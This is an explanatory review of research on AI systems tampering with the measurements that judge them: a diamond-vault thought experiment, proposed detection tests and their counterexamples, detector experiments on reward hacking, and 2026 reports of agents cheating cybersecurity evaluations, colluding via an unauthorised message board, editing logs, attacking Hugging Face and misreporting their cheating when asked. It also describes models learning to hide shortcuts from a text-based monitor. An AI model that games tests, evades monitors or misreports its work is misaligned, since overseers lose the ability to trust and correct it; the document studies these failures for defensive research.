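The refutation also doesn't give the owner a practical way to search for tampering. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The episode does make it less safe to infer that a problem is hard because nobody has found a fast algorithm for it. If a better algorithm broke the assumptions behind obfuscation, the backdoor theorem would lose its support. That would be encouraging for the owner, but it wouldn't by itself provide a detector.

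### Must a dangerous model know what it is doing?

One fallback is to question whether this situation can arise, because it would be so strange. A predictor that related to diamonds as the Fermat test relates to primes would have a very weak grasp of diamonds. It could help a planner carry out an elaborate theft, but in some sense it wouldn't "know" whether the diamond was still there. Perhaps any model capable of that much planning must know whether the diamond is there.

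ARC outlines three tasks for turning this into a safeguard. Researchers would define knowledge so that dangerous models count as knowing that they are tampering, design methods that detect any tampering a model knows about, and then verify that the model in use understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply. They might show, for instance, that a model can't be in the position of the Fermat test if it understands the world mechanically, by tracking parts and how they act on each other. Primality, by contrast, may have little internal structure to represent. Alternatively, researchers could link knowledge to the ability to answer questions honestly, and watch for signs that a model was finding such questions harder.

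This approach seems to suit the vault example. A diamond has a weight and a position, and a theft takes time and leaves other traces, so representing where the diamond is helps a predictor in many ways. It may help less in a takeover. If machines will eventually fill the archive with stock footage, a final-record predictor can forecast that footage without representing what happened to the diamond. It still has to represent the machines editing the archive, so it is probably better to ask about the editing.

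Another commenter argued that tampering without knowledge is just a lack of skill, since an AI can't use a method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the planner needs only a correct forecast that an action will look good. It would have no reason to choose a form of interference that never entered the predictor's reasoning. The danger arises when the reasoning the predictor learned from ordinary data also correctly forecasts that a tampering plan will succeed. Christiano also warned against excusing such a failure by saying that the model didn't know, because "knowledge" is still vague enough to explain away any failure nobody understands.

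### Leaving out a step

The other fallback is a test based on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to make sensors disagree. Suppose a plan lets the thief take the diamond, puts a picture in front of the camera and places a rock on the pressure plate. The owner asks the predictor what would happen if the vault skipped some of these steps.

| Tampering steps kept | Camera | Pressure plate | Do they agree? |
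|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and rock | Diamond | Loaded | Yes |
| Picture only | Diamond | Empty | No |
| Rock only | No diamond | Loaded | No |
| Neither | No diamond | Empty | Yes |

With an honest plan, the sensors still agree when a step is left out. If the vault doesn't lock the door, for example, the thief takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. The owner could therefore refuse any plan for which carrying out some subset of its steps would make the sensors contradict each other. Unlike a test for unfamiliar reasons, this test could approve a new kind of trap.

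A former ARC researcher considers the idea clever but raises several objections. The most basic is that nobody has an algorithm for it. If plans were in English, the owner could delete sentences, but these plans are long strings of commands that people can't read. The researcher still encourages experiments with crude deletions and with adding noise to the model's internal values, since both might reveal something. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation for why a plan works, which is harder to make sense of than deleting parts of the plan itself. For example, part of the explanation for a successful lock is that gravity stays constant, and it is unclear what the sensors should show if someone deletes that part.

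The number of subsets is also a problem, since a 20-step plan has about a million and a 50-step plan has about 10^15. The former researcher expects that an efficient search could handle them. Leaving out one step at a time takes only 50 forecasts for a 50-step plan, but a planner could defeat that check by putting two pictures in front of every camera. Checking every pair as well would take another 1,225 forecasts, and the planner could defeat that by using three pictures.

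Delegated tampering would often escape the test because it rarely stops halfway. A hostile third party causes the opposite error, a problem that Roger and colleagues also raised. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and two cameras from a thief. If the owner leaves out the steps that protect the diamond and the first camera, the thief takes the diamond and covers that camera with a picture, but the second camera shows an empty pedestal, so the test rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when the former researcher described it.

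Christiano's counterexample to a closely related proposal is a plan that fails completely if anything in it changes. The AI first installs a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Under the proposal, leaving out action 34,279 should produce a half-finished fake, but here it stops the motors and no tampering happens. An owner who refuses any plan with an unnecessary oddity would probably refuse this one. A less artificial version would be harder to refuse, because an honest plan could be equally brittle in a chaotic environment, where changing the 17th action might alter which actions are possible by the 140th.

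### One edit to the whole archive

The proposal assumes that tampering with several sensors takes several steps, which may not be true in a datacenter. The analysis below applies the proposal to the earlier example, in which machines break into the server room on Tuesday and replace the footage on Friday. This version has two cameras, one in the corridor and one in the server room. The table shows what a final-record predictor would forecast if the owner left out one editing command.

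| How the machines edit the archive | Corridor file | Server-room file | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command per file, with the corridor edit left out | Machines | Empty room | No |
| One command for the whole archive, left out | Machines | Machines | Yes |

In the second case, when the owner leaves out the edit, the sensors consistently show a break-in. They also consistently show something bad when the owner leaves out an essential step of an honest plan. The test checks for contradictions, so it passes the takeover. Adding cameras wouldn't help, because the same command would replace their files too. If the owner used the test to screen plans, the planner would tend to select takeovers that edit everything at once.

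The owner could check whether a command changes the predicted footage of the past, instead of looking for a contradiction. Nothing the vault does on Friday can affect what happened on Tuesday. If the predicted footage of Tuesday shows an empty corridor with a Friday command and a corridor full of machines without it, the command must alter the record. This check would catch the single edit and work with only one camera. It would also flag a legitimate command to repair a damaged file, but people could examine those cases one by one.

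This check would also fail if the plan used machines that need no further instructions. Suppose the plan's last command, at 10:00 on Tuesday, releases machines that will seize the server and rewrite the archive on their own. There is then no Friday command to leave out. Leaving out the 10:00 command cancels both the break-in and the edit, so the forecast for Tuesday shows the same empty corridor as before.

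## How well has the detection of tampered measurements worked in practice?

Disagreement between sensors can also be used to train a detector. Roger and colleagues tried this in 2023 and describe their results as the first to exploit the structure that ARC's theory had pointed to. Their language models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so the experiment is now dated. Like the vault problem, it has a predictor, several measurements, and an outcome that the measurements can be wrong about, and it lacks only the planner.

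### Four datasets and one score

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome. The trusted set contains easy examples in which every measurement matches the outcome. The untrusted set contains harder examples, in which the measurements sometimes all look good even though the desired outcome is absent. Roger and colleagues train a language model to predict the measurements in both sets, including the false ones. They then try to use the model to detect when good measurements are false, without showing it the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

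To score a detector, they take one real success and one fake at random from the cases where every measurement looks good. The score is the probability that the detector ranks the real success higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. (This is a version of AUROC, a standard measure in machine learning.)

The first dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond object. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. These actions may remove objects, add decoys or replace the functions that inspect the vault. The program then prints the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and a description of the contents. The diamond is safe if the list still contains a diamond object at the end. In one kind of fake, the robber takes the diamond after somebody has rewritten the description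 function to always print "Diamond".

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for actions, which never produce a fake, and 76 hard ones. The trusted set has 5,000 examples built only from easy templates. The untrusted set has 20,000 built from both kinds:

| Measurements in the untrusted set | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All good, diamond present | 40% | 8,000 |
| All good, diamond gone | 10% | 2,000 |
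| Some good and some bad | 15% | 3,000 |
| All bad | 35% | 7,000 |

One in five of the apparent successes is fake. The examples used for scoring leave out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. A detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both be useful, but they would disagree about these cases.

The second dataset contains stories written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In each story, an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline explains its plan, and the story ends before anyone carries out the plan. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking the transactions, and whether the account would really hold the money. Some of the AI systems plan to build a fake bank website or intercept the auditor's calls.

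The trusted stories use very simple language. To make the untrusted ones harder, Roger and colleagues included plans that earn real money by methods that sound like tampering, such as hacking, and plans where outsiders try to make a successful system look like a failure. Of the 3,825 training stories, 11 per cent are trusted, 16 per cent are real successes and 13 per cent are fakes. Both the measurements and the "truth" are one language model's assessments of a fictional plan, which is a serious limitation.

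The other two datasets resemble the vault example less. In one, a model is given a text and a list of conditional edits, and has to determine whether the last condition holds. The measurements check for the features that the last edit would add, but other edits can add similar features. In the other dataset, the model has to determine whether a computer program is correct. The measurements are 5 to 10 test cases, and a fake is a faulty program that passes them all.

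### Detectors trained without labelled fakes

The simplest baseline trains a model on the trusted set and hopes that what it learns will carry over. A second baseline uses the measurement predictor itself, in case it is more confident about real successes than about fakes. Roger and colleagues compared these with four other techniques. Three of them use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values:

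- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The hope is that partial tampering and complete tampering look alike inside the predictor.
- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted set. It works if fakes look stranger to the predictor than real successes do.
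- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the internal values that encodes "all the measurements look good". It then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that the probe will have to use the outcome itself.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the predictor, but leaves out its combined forecast ("all the measurements look good") on untrusted examples where that forecast would be right. The predictor then has less reason to connect signs of tampering to the combined forecast.

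For a ceiling, they trained a probe on the true outcomes, which a real owner wouldn't have.

| Dataset | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | All four techniques did better | Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts |
| Stories | The three probes did better, with evidence of tampering best | Clearly worse than a nearly perfect ceiling |
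| Conditional edits | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness did better | Clearly worse |
| Program correctness | None did better | A large gap |

On the vault programs, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no technique came close to the ceiling on this dataset, but in a summary table that four did. The scores are better evidence that tampering can be detected without labelled fakes than they are for either description of how close the techniques came to the ceiling.

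A detector with a score of 0.93 may still reject many real successes in use. If its outputs for real successes and for fakes follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 5 per cent of the fakes rejects about a third of the real successes. Roger and colleagues showed that an owner could set such a threshold by fitting two bell curves to unlabelled outputs. Aiming for 5 per cent, they let through 3.8 per cent of fakes with one probe and 3.5 per cent with the other.

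In further tests on the vault programs, the techniques worked about as well on kinds of action absent from training, which is encouraging for an owner who expects new tricks. But they also worked about as well after Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords with arbitrary letters. This suggests that the detectors relied mostly on patterns in the artificial data, and little on the model's earlier knowledge of how programs behave.

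The probe for evidence of tampering failed on a version of the stories in which the text itself stated whether the auditor would find such evidence. It apparently learned to recognise whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether there was tampering, and these differ when tampering succeeds completely, because the auditor then finds nothing. This is a small experimental example of the human simulator. Training a whole model for the task, rather than only a probe on top of the predictor, raised the score to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions.

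### Is tampering easier to detect than other mistakes?

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering may be detectable because it has two features that a detector can use. Failed attempts tend to leave the measurements in disagreement, and a fake lacks the shared cause, the diamond, that normally makes them agree. Both features are familiar from ARC's proposals.

An imaginary interpreter called Rob, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted data, illustrates the missing shared cause. Rob follows the predictor's calculation for the first measurement and then has to guess the other two. For a real success, Rob recognises the step where the predictor computes that the diamond is in the vault, so he expects the other measurements to be good as well. For a fake, he doesn't recognise how the first measurement came out good and can't guess the rest. This assumes that the predictor computes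 the diamond's location once and uses it for every measurement. Rob couldn't tell real successes from fakes if the predictor handled untrusted cases in an entirely different way.

The results fit the argument loosely. The vault programs and the stories have both parts of the structure, and the techniques did best there. In the conditional edits and the program tests, failed attempts leave no strong evidence, because measurements can disagree for reasons other than tampering. But the predictors were also much worse at forecasting measurements on those two datasets, scoring 0.75 and 0.80 against more than 0.9 on the others. Either difference could explain the weaker results, and four datasets are too few to tell which does. Exclusion fine-tuning gives another reason for caution. A simpler procedure without its main component scored 0.90 on the vault programs, slightly more than the full technique,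 so the technique seems to work for some reason other than the one that motivated it.

The Redwood researchers later compared their problem with weak-to-strong generalization, where the goal is for a strong model to outperform the weak supervisor that trains it. Researchers at OpenAI had studied this by training large models on labels from small ones. They encouraged the large model to answer confidently, on the idea that the truth might be more prominent inside it than the supervisor's errors. This helped on some tasks but not reliably. The Redwood researchers reply that in a model trained on human writing, or on measurements that are often false, "what people think" may well be more prominent than "what is true".

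They consider measurement tampering a more promising special case because the measurements are good enough unless somebody interferes with them, so the supervisor makes no innocent mistakes. Interference also has the structure described above, and they know of no particular reason why that structure should disappear from a model that represents its measurements prominently. Their main reservation is that they have no precise definition of the structure, so they cannot test whether a given dataset has it.

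The special case may also leave out much of what people want from AI. Roger and colleagues think it covers a system running a power plant, where serious failures, such as producing no electricity, are concrete and soon visible. It covers research much less well if people can recognise good work only once the whole problem is solved. The reviewer who found the definitions slippery went further and doubted that robust, redundant measurements are possible for most important tasks. They disagree about how many tasks resemble running a power plant, which no benchmark can settle.

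### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" models

Johnston and colleagues tested a purer form of mechanistic anomaly detection, with no disagreeing measurements for the detector to learn from. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained any of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained any of 16 "Bob-like" names. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so a model can produce the same answer for two different reasons.

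The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on picking out the Bob-like cases among hard questions, all with new names. A typical detector recorded the model's internal values on these trusted questions and measured how far the values for a new case were from the average, allowing for their normal spread. The table gives scores for four of the tasks, averaged over the detectors.

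| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned the two modes of behaviour in both of the last two tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference. (The population questions were also flawed, because the correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones.) Using a different detector seldom helped. Most of those that read internal values made nearly the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them.

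Detectors that also used unlabelled test cases did better. The best of them averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors that used only trusted data. The trusted-data figures are the relevant ones for a takeover, because an owner has to catch it the first time.

The best trusted-data detector on Mistral scored 0.860 when the two modes gave the same answer and 0.836 when they gave different ones. The theory requires that a detector not depend on the answer being wrong, and this one evidently didn't. But a detector that had only learned to recognise the type of name would show the same pattern. An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and introducing more names made detection harder on most tasks, which is some evidence that this happened.

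### Detectors trained on labelled cheating

Most recent work trains detectors on labelled examples to find reward hacking in language models. These detectors score much higher, but the problem is easier. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, an open model, to solve programming problems. Prompts encouraged the model to take shortcuts. In one version it could edit the tests that judged its program, and in the other it could only read them. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts with the help of tests that Qwen never saw.

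Jiang and colleagues separate attempted shortcuts from successful ones. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, its tampering has not worked, and a dataset labelled by success would count the attempt as honest. Detectors trained on such labels scored only 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts when the tests were editable. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked attempted cheating as more honest than honest work. Training on attempts raised the scores to between 0.96 and 0.998. The same should apply to the vault, where an owner who labels failed tampering as ordinary failure loses the most informative examples.

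The best detector combines the model's internal values with simple features of the finished files and scores 0.997 on new problems. The file features alone score 0.985, so most of the evidence was visible in the files. It wouldn't be visible there if a plan fooled everyone who inspected the result. Performance also depends on which kinds of cheating the training data includes. Detectors trained without examples of test tampering scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on it.

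Even an excellent detector is hard to use when cheating is rare. On new problems, the best detector caught 99 per cent of shortcuts and flagged 1 per cent of honest attempts. When Qwen wasn't encouraged to take shortcuts, it took them in 0.9 per cent of attempts, or 900 in every 100,000. If the detector were equally accurate on these attempts, it would catch 891 of the 900 shortcuts but also flag 991 honest attempts, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

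Jiang and colleagues also used a detector to penalise cheating during training, which Roger and colleagues hadn't tried. The model's reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty weight times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows one series of runs, in which the model could pass some of the training problems only by cheating.

| Penalty weight | Reward for a shortcut that passes and is fully detected | Cheating among passing programs | Honest passes among all attempts |
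|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest failure earns 0, so with a weight of 0.5 a model still gains by cheating even if the detector always catches it. At higher weights, training might have taught the model to hide its cheating rather than stop. That happened with a detector that read only the words of the program. The detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments, and cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing programs in training. The detector that read internal values kept working for at least 120 steps of training, and for 360 in some runs. Much longer training or a stronger model might still defeat it. These runs used the version with read-only tests, so the model was writing programs to fit the tests and could not alter them.

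In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained versions of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They trained their monitor only on text from the versions that had seen no reward hacking or nothing but reward hacking. On the other versions, the monitor agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) between 0.76 and 0.95. But the monitor's training texts were labelled by which version of the model wrote them, not by whether they cheated. The monitor may therefore partly be detecting that a model was trained on reward hacking, which would be of little help with a predictor whose forecasts are all accurate.

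The most important distinction for the vault is between "the diamond is there" and "the readings will show a diamond". *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) makes the equivalent distinction for reward, using separate probes for whether a model judges a solution correct, whether it predicts that the imperfect reward will accept the solution, and how it reasons about exploiting the difference. The candidate solutions stay the same throughout training, so a change in a probe's reading reflects a change in the model. However, the labels come from the same model's answers to questions, so the probes could inherit any mistakes in those answers.

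### What the experiments hold fixed

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance what the measurements are. In the vault programs, the tampering happens while the program runs, before it prints its three readings. The researchers then store the readings, and nobody changes them again. In the stories, the fictional system can deceive the auditor but can't alter GPT-4's stored predictions. Qwen can delete a test from its own copy of the files but can't access the hidden tests or the labels.

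In these datasets, all the interference happens before the first record is made. The camera-output, first-record and final-record interpretations give the same forecast for every example, so a perfect score on any of the datasets wouldn't show which interpretation a model had learned. The benchmarks test whether a detector can find tampering like a picture taped over the lens, but they include no cases like the forged archive.

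Most of these experiments also lack a planner. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and applied no pressure to evade detection, a gap they leave for later work. Jiang and colleagues begin to fill it with their penalty experiments, but they use a small model and a short list of possible tricks.

### Do deployed systems interfere with what measures them?

Cases from 2026 show that AI agents do interfere with their evaluations, sometimes persistently. These agents are language models, and none of them chose its actions by comparing forecasts of sensor data. The cases are evidence about whether capable systems are willing to tamper when tampering seems to benefit them, but they don't test the datacenter argument, which depends on what a predictor treats as a sensor reading.

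METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

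The best-documented case followed a month later. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research learned about OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within hours they could produce the answer to any task. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it could see they had cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most commonly to find out how the scorer worked.

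Their efforts reached several points on the chain from task to record:

| Part of the evaluation | Nearest equivalent in the vault | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Replacing the diamond with something easier to guard | Altered the programs they were meant to attack, to make them easier |
| Grader | Influencing the person who judges the footage | Gathered information about the scorer and tried to trick it |
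| Transcript as it is written | Taping a picture over the lens | Made a transcript show one command while another ran |
| Stored log | Rewriting the archive | Edited some logs after the event, though not the ones behind the transcripts |

The last row comes closest to the forged archive. The agents knew that the logs they could reach weren't the source of the transcripts, but they edited them anyway. Greenblatt reports no successful change to the source itself. The transcripts can't completely rule one out, because a perfect edit would also have removed its own traces from them. Still, the investigators found false outputs in more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts, and these were simple trials that were easy to notice. The agents also seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely to deceive people.

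It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents in general. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and the investigators couldn't run it themselves. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* raised two further problems. The investigators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, so many agents could only cheat or fail. They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly on a model that had taken part in the incident. In one case the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

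Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that cheating isn't confined to one company's models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in some of its 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
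| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the gaps between neighbours in this list, but probably not the gap between the first and the last. Much of this cheating also doesn't count as tampering. The models had to find a hidden string by a set route, and some found it by a shortcut or a forbidden action. The string is still correct, but finding it that way doesn't show that the model has the skill the task was designed to measure.

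AISI also tried to detect cheating by asking models directly whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as permitted, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.
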